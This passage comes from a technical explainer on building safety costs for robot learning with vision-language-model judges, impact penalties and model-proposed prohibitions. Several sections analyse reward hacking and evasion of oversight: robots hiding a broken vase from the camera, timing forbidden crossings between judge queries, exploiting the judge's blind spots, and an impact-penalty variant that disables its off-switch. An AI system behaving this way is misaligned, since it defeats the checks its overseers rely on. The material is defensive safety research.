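0.922(1 − a) + 0.078a = 0.727

which gives a ≈ 0.23. On this simple account, the model handled the negation correctly about three times out of four. That is much better than CLIP's 3% on one set of negated choices in NegBench, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

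These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Even so, a designer has little reason to use the negated question when the affirmative one would provide the same information.

Affirmative wording doesn't guarantee a good cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, Qwen2-VL-7B's "yes" probability for the danger captions rose by about 0.3 standard deviations shortly before collisions, while the similarity score of a larger CLIP model rose by 0.8. This shows that a generative model isn't always the better detector, although it doesn't directly test the vase question, because predicting a crash is harder than recognising a vase that has already fallen. Tetteh and Fleming also report in their June preprint that the safety gains they found with CLIP didn't carry over to Qwen2-VL.

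### Hidden vases

Some questions give the robot an incentive to hide the damage, even if the judge describes every frame correctly. The table assumes that all of the judge's answers are correct.

| What the frame shows | "Is the vase lying on its side?" | "Is an upright vase visible?" |
|---|---|---|
| An upright vase | No, cost 0 | Yes, cost 0 |
| A fallen vase | Yes, cost 1 | No, cost 1 |
| No vase | No, cost 0 | No, cost 1 |

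With the first question, the robot can end the cost by pushing the fallen vase out of view. With the second, the cost continues while the vase is hidden, but it also applies whenever the robot's arm blocks the view of an upright vase. If every way of placing the cup blocks the view for a few frames, no policy can place the cup and meet a cost limit of zero.

Allowing a third answer, "cannot tell", separates these cases. The program could keep the last clear answer while the arm is in the way, and add a cost if the vase stays out of view for too long. It could also add the cost for a fallen vase only when the answer changes from "upright" to "fallen", so that a vase already broken at the start adds none. The designer has to write these rules in code, but they use only the judge's answers, so the code doesn't have to recognise a vase.

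### Brief events and the cost of asking

A robot may cross the red zone between two questions. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a generative model to answer questions about short video clips, such as whether a robot had completed its task. They reduced the clips from 30 frames per second to one frame per second. At that rate, a half-second crossing would appear in a sampled frame only half the time.

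How the program combines the answers also matters. For tasks defined by the final state, Du and colleagues checked only the first and last clips of an episode. For tasks defined by a behaviour, they counted the episode as a success if any clip received a "yes". A prohibition on the red zone needs this second rule, because the robot may enter the zone after the first clip and leave before the last.

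Clips can also provide evidence about causes. A model that sees several frames could answer "no" to "Did the robot knock over the vase?" when a passer-by did it. But Du and colleagues used human labels to train their model to recognise success, and the training data for a simulated household included about 547,000 trajectories. Examples of violations would have to be collected separately, and some would be expensive or dangerous to produce on a real robot.

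Asking more often catches more events but takes longer. At 5 milliseconds per frame, CLIP takes about 14 hours to score the humanoid's 10 million training steps one after another. If a yes-or-no answer took 0.1 seconds, asking one question at every step would take almost 12 days. Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and each additional prohibition adds a question. DriveVLM-RL limits the computation by calling its generative model only when a detector finds a relevant object.

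In some of their experiments, Tetteh and Fleming queried CLIP only at every fourth step and reused the last score in between. If a cost worked this way, a three-frame crossing would have a three-in-four chance of including a query, and the cost would then apply for four steps. On average it would apply for three steps, the same as with a query at every step.

That average assumes the robot crosses at a random time. If the queries come at steps 4, 8 and 12, a robot in the zone during steps 5, 6 and 7 incurs no cost. When every episode starts the same way, the robot can learn this timing during training. Querying each step with a probability of one in four, and multiplying any cost by four, removes the advantage of timing the crossing. The expected cost is then 3 no matter when the robot crosses, though about 42% of crossings still go unnoticed.

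### Agents that exploit the judge

The robot can learn to exploit gaps in the judge's perception in the same way. Suppose again that a careless swing saves time worth 0.50, and that the robot receives a one-off penalty of 1 if the judge detects the fallen vase. If the judge detects 98% of falls, the swing changes the expected return by 0.50 − 0.98 = −0.48, so the robot avoids it. But if the judge detects only 40% of falls when the vase lands partly behind the cup, toppling it in that direction changes the expected return by 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10, and the robot learns to do so.

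The judge's detection rate then drops from 98% to 40%, although the judge hasn't changed. A larger penalty helps only if the judge detects some of these falls. The designer therefore needs to know how well the judge detects the hardest violations, which an average over recorded frames doesn't show. One precaution is to have people check frames from the trained robot, including those the judge labeled safe, and correct the judge before training continues.

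The agents that Lou and colleagues trained on predicted costs had few true violations, which suggests that they didn't exploit the judge much. But the program describing the scene used simulator data, so the agents couldn't hide lava from it. A robot in front of a camera has more ways to affect the images the judge receives.

Fewer violations don't prove that the judge works, either. In a driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP's scores to weight a reward bonus. The share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost was 28.1% without the bonus and 19.2% with it. The share was 17.6% with a constant weight and 21.0% with weights recorded in a different episode. The differences between the three versions with a bonus were too small to detect, so the improvement didn't depend on CLIP recognising danger in the current frame. A designer can test a yes-or-no judge the same way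 by training one robot on the judge's answers and another on answers recorded in other episodes.

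## Side effects that the prompt does not name

Every method so far needs somebody to write the prohibition down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a vase to explain why this isn't enough. A robot has to move a box across a room, a vase of water stands in its path, and the reward depends only on the box. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise knocking it over, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of the room gives the robot no incentive to protect the rest, so it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain in the task.

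Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to look for a general remedy for side effects. Side effects tend to be harmful, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They are also similar across tasks; for example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

### What a silent prompt rewards

A hand-coded reward for placing the cup gives the vase zero weight, but a similarity reward for "a cup on the table" penalizes it, because any extra object in the frame lowers the cosine, as the vase did in the earlier calculation. If the frame shows n objects with equal, orthogonal features and the prompt names one of them, the cosine is 1/√n. With five objects, sweeping the four unnamed ones off the table raises the cosine from 0.45 to 1.00. Kang and colleagues found a similar tendency in real photographs.

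With real embeddings, toppling the vase could raise or lower the score. The prompt doesn't mention the vase, so the effect depends on which pictures accompanied captions about cups in CLIP's training data. If those pictures mostly showed tidy rooms, toppling the vase may lower the score. If they were mostly close-ups of cups, knocking it out of view may raise the score. Over 60 frames, a change of 0.01 per frame would outweigh the time saved by the careless swing of the arm in the earlier example. The designer can measure such effects by scoring test frames, but only for objects they think to test.

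### Penalising lost options

An impact penalty discourages changes in general, without a list of forbidden outcomes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at step t as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1))

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from s′, and β is a weight. The penalty should be large enough to make the robot walk around a vase, but not so large that the robot won't break eggs when asked for an omelette.

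For d, they start from reachability. Let N be the number of steps that a policy π needs to get from state x to state y. Then

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

where the discount γ_r is at most 1. If γ_r = 1, R is just the highest probability of ever reaching y. One possible penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

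d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Suppose the state of a room depends only on whether each of three vases is whole or broken. There are eight possible states, and all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, so with γ_r = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking three gives 0.875. The penalty increases with the damage, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with more vases, breaking the tenth would add about 0.001.

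Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest expected return that the agent could still earn under R_i after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The modified reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)]

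The denominator removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' arbitrary scale. Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing leaves attainable returns of 10, 8 and 2. If toppling the vase reduces the 8 to 0, the fraction is 8/20 = 0.4. With the default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.27.

The auxiliary functions can be random. If half of all states contain a whole vase, a random function has an even chance of giving its highest value to one of them, and breaking the vase makes that state unreachable. With five such functions, the chance that none gives its highest value to a state with a whole vase is about 3%. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, five were enough to prevent side effects.

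### The vase on the conveyor belt

The baseline matters as much as the measure. The simplest baseline is the starting state. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing all episode. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would have reached if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of square cells. In the first, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach a goal cell, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. In the second, a vase moves along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The third comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has to push a box out of its way, and taking the shortest route pushes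 the box into a corner, where it can't be recovered. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away from the person | Rescues the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase | Avoids the corner |

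With the starting-state baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including a person eating sushi. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes the failure with the vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for every step the vase stays intact. Suppose the rescue earns a reward of 50, the penalty is 1 per step, and 18 steps remain after the rescue. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 18 = 32. Putting it back after two steps earns 50 − 2 = 48, because the vase then breaks and the world matches the baseline again. The penalty causes this damage, since an agent without one almost always left the rescued vase alone.

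The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue once, when it happens. Putting the vase back on the belt is then a new deviation, since doing nothing would leave it safe. Detecting the harm requires looking ahead, because the vase is still whole when it lands on the belt. By the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step wouldn't save it, so comparing only the present states would always miss the loss. Both papers therefore simulate several steps of inaction from each of the two states and compare the results.

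Turner and colleagues ran five tests, which also covered bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. Their method passed all five with the stepwise baseline and a nine-step lookahead. With the inaction baseline it put the vase back on the belt, and with the starting-state baseline it blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. A version that penalised only losses of attainable return disabled the off-switch, because staying switched on is a gain compared with shutdown. The original form of relative reachability failed two tests, but the researchers expect it to pass with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. These design choices therefore seem to matter more than whether the penalty is based on states or rewards.

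### What impact penalties cost

Penalising change can stop the agent from doing its task. In the tests of attainable utility preservation, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary return to 0, so the full penalty λ applied. The goal was worth 1, so reaching it earned the agent 1 − λ, and the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1.

Finding a good weight is harder for a designer than it was in the experiments. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each gridworld and kept the one with the best true performance, which counted side effects. The results show that a suitable weight exists, but a designer who could measure true performance would have little need for an impact penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Some bad outcomes,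 such as broken vases, could still occur under this guarantee.

"Doing nothing" can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent measured against that baseline wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. The same applies to an arm that holds a heavy cup above the vase, if doing nothing means letting go.

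Relative reachability is also hard to compute because it compares every pair of states, which is possible on a grid but not for a robot with a camera. The experiments used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. However, because the penalty depends on the simulator's state rather than an image, hiding a broken vase behind a box doesn't reduce it.

Impact penalties only suit prohibitions on lasting changes. A robot that drives through the red zone and out again loses no options and changes nothing lasting, so an impact penalty treats those cells like any other floor, whatever the baseline.

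### Learning from an intact vase

An impact penalty doesn't distinguish changes people want from changes they don't. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked for evidence of what people want in the current state of their surroundings. If people have been walking around a fragile vase for weeks and it is still whole, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

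An intact vase can be strong evidence that a person was careful. Suppose a careless person breaks the vase on 10% of trips across the room, and a careful one on 0.1%. After 30 trips, the probability that the vase is still intact is about 4% if the person is careless and 97% if the person is careful. If both were equally likely beforehand, seeing it intact raises the probability that the person is careful to about 96%. But if the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would be intact either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

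The algorithm applies this reasoning to whole reward functions. Let θ be the weights that a person, Alice, places on features such as the number of broken vases, and let s₀ be the state in which the robot starts work. The algorithm looks for the θ that maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions by which Alice could have arrived at s₀. It assumes that she usually, but not always, chose actions that served her preferences. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the specified one. Shah and colleagues compared this with relative reachability and with a penalty on the distance between the current features and those of s₀:

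| Test | Distance from the first state | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest path | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Fragile toy train moving round a track | Breaks the train | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Train that needs a new battery, which the task reward doesn't mention | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
| Vase on a route that Alice never took | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

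The distance penalty led the robot to break the train on purpose, because a broken train stays in one place. Both penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot replaced the battery only when it used the inferred preferences. The last row covers the vase in the corner. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point, it considered every possible one. Some of the routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

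In another test, the specified reward was zero, and the robot began harvesting apples because Alice had. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because the robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one it was given. Their method also relied on hand-written features and a known model of the environment. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned networks and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That shows the idea works beyond grids, but reproducing a skill does not test whether a robot avoids breaking a vase.

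This approach might reveal an unstated red zone. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot can infer from a pristine carpet next to a paved path that people avoid the carpet. It could not infer this from a hard floor that shows no tracks.

### Distance from the first frame

A vision-language model offers a cheap impact measure that needs neither a simulator nor hand-written features. With v₀ as the embedding of the episode's first frame, and all vectors of length one, the reward could be

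R(s) = g · v(s) − β(1 − v₀ · v(s)) = (g + βv₀) · v(s) − β

The second form shows that the penalty amounts to a second goal of making the picture look as it did at the start. *Reward-Zero* uses the same comparison with the opposite sign.

In the toy calculation for the vase, with "a cup on the table" as the prompt and β = 1, the scores are:

| Frame | Prompt alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
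| Cup not yet placed, vase upright (first frame) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cup not yet placed, vase knocked over | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Cup placed, vase upright | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Cup placed, vase knocked over | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Cup placed, vase out of view | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For any weight β between 0.41 and 2.41, the permitted outcome now scores highest, and hiding the vase no longer helps because the first frame shows the vase. If β is smaller, the robot scores highest by hiding the vase, and if β is larger, it scores highest by never placing the cup.

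But the penalty for placing the cup is 0.29, the same as for knocking over the vase from the first frame. The measure can't distinguish the intended change from the side effect, so the method works only if the goal prompt outweighs the penalty. It does for one cup, but a robot told to tidy a messy room has to change most of the picture. The arm's movement also changes every frame, possibly by more than a crack in the vase would.

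The first frame is a starting-state baseline, so using it brings back the incentive to interfere. As daylight fades, a robot could raise its reward by turning on a lamp. This is much like the feature distance that made the robot break the toy train. Amodei and colleagues add that the result depends on how the system represents the state, since one representation might treat a spinning fan as constant and another as constantly changing. CLIP's embedding was not chosen with this question in mind.

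Prompts could instead supply the auxiliary rewards for attainable utility preservation. A designer might write a few dozen affirmative prompts, such as "a vase standing on a table" and "a closed drawer". Turner and colleagues suggest a small set of task-related auxiliary rewards for agents that observe only part of their environment, though they didn't use prompts. The penalty would depend on which of the described scenes the robot could still bring about, not on what the current frame shows. For example, a robot that has hidden a vase can make it stand on the table again only if the vase is unbroken.

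The arbitrary level of CLIP's scores would also affect how large a penalty seems relative to the total return. Suppose a frame with the vase upright scores 0.26 on the vase's prompt and any other frame scores 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.95, breaking the vase lowers the attainable return from 5.2 to 5.0, a loss of about 4%. If the designer subtracts 0.25 from every score, the loss becomes 100%. The robot would also have to learn a separate value function for every prompt.

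### Asking a model for the missing prohibitions

A generative model can propose prohibitions that the designer forgot. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such a system for a robot arm:

1. Depth cameras record the scene, and a program builds a 3D map of the objects and labels them using CLIP.
2. The language model GPT-4o receives the name of the object in the gripper and, one at a time, the names of the objects in the scene. It judges which positions are unsafe (a cup of water above a laptop), where the arm should move cautiously, and whether it may rotate what it holds.
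3. A program turns each unsafe position into a region of space, described by a function h that is positive outside the region and zero at its boundary.
4. A safety filter replaces each command with the closest one that satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The condition in the last step limits how fast the arm can approach the boundary and stops it from going further once it gets there. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² for normal movement and h²/4 for cautious movement, so at h = 0.4 the arm could approach at a rate of at most 0.16 normally and 0.04 cautiously. Because the filter acts on commands and not on rewards, the robot can't make up for a violation by doing the task faster.

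On a test set with just over 50 correct constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them when asked about one pair of objects at a time, and 60% of its proposals were correct. When asked for the whole list at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. The pairwise figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data.

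When people steered the arm without a filter in a scene with books, a cup of water was in a forbidden position 70% of the time. An ordinary collision filter reduced this only to 65%, while the new filter reduced it to zero, as it did in all eight combinations of scene and object. But these percentages only count violations of constraints that the system itself generated, so they show that the filter enforces those constraints but not whether any are missing. People completed 132 bottle transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it, so it didn't slow them down.

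In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated rules on a much larger scale. Given photographs of homes and offices, a vision-language model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and rules against the bad ones. Other programs combined the rules into a "constitution", a text that a designer places before every request to the robot's model. One constitution condensed 765 rules into 306 lines.

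The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models can tell when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. With the best generated constitution, the model's answers matched people's judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none, but about one answer in six was still wrong. Repeatedly finding a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and amending the rule raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The benchmark tests only instructions, so it would not detect a robot arm hitting a vase while carrying out a harmless instruction such as "Put the cup on the table."

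*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) extends the benchmark to injury risks in video and to the limits of a particular robot, such as a 10 kg payload per arm. *ARC* (2026) summarises its findings as three gaps: models understand danger better in text than in video, they don't reason adequately about a specific robot's body, and small models that run on the robot do worse than large ones in the cloud. All three matter for a reward model that has to judge camera frames quickly.

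*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can detect unsafe actions in the home. *HomeGuard* (2026) attributes missed hidden risks in the home to unfocused perception rather than weak reasoning, and directs the model's attention to the relevant parts of the scene. If that diagnosis is right, a model may overlook the vase behind the cup even when it has learned that vases break.

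### Named prohibitions and general penalties

The approaches fail in different situations:

| What the robot does | Prohibition named by the designer | Impact penalty | Prohibition proposed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a lamp that nobody mentioned | Missed | Penalised | Penalised if the model lists it |
| Crosses the red zone and leaves | Penalised | Missed | Penalised if the model can infer the rule |
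| Breaks eggs for an omelette | Allowed | Penalised, but worth it if the task reward is high enough | Allowed if the model takes the task into account |

A designer could therefore name the red zone in the prompt and use an impact penalty to protect the lamp. Krakovna and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues tested their methods with hand-written task rewards on grids, so their results don't show how an impact penalty would work alongside a similarity reward. The first difficulty would be choosing the penalty's weight. If finishing the task raises the cosine similarity by only 0.05, a penalty of 0.27 for an unavoidable change could keep the robot from starting.

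Proposed prohibitions are easier to combine with a similarity reward, because each can become a negative goal or a yes-or-no question about the frame. A longer list takes more time to check and produces more false alarms. At the precision and recall that Brunke and colleagues measured, a scene with 50 real constraints would produce about 80 proposals, over 30 of them unnecessary. Asking 80 questions one after another, at 0.1 seconds per answer, takes 8 seconds per frame. If each question had a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per frame, and the errors were independent, almost every 100-step episode without a violation would contain at least one false alarm. A person could shorten the list before training starts, which is much easier than writing it from scratch.
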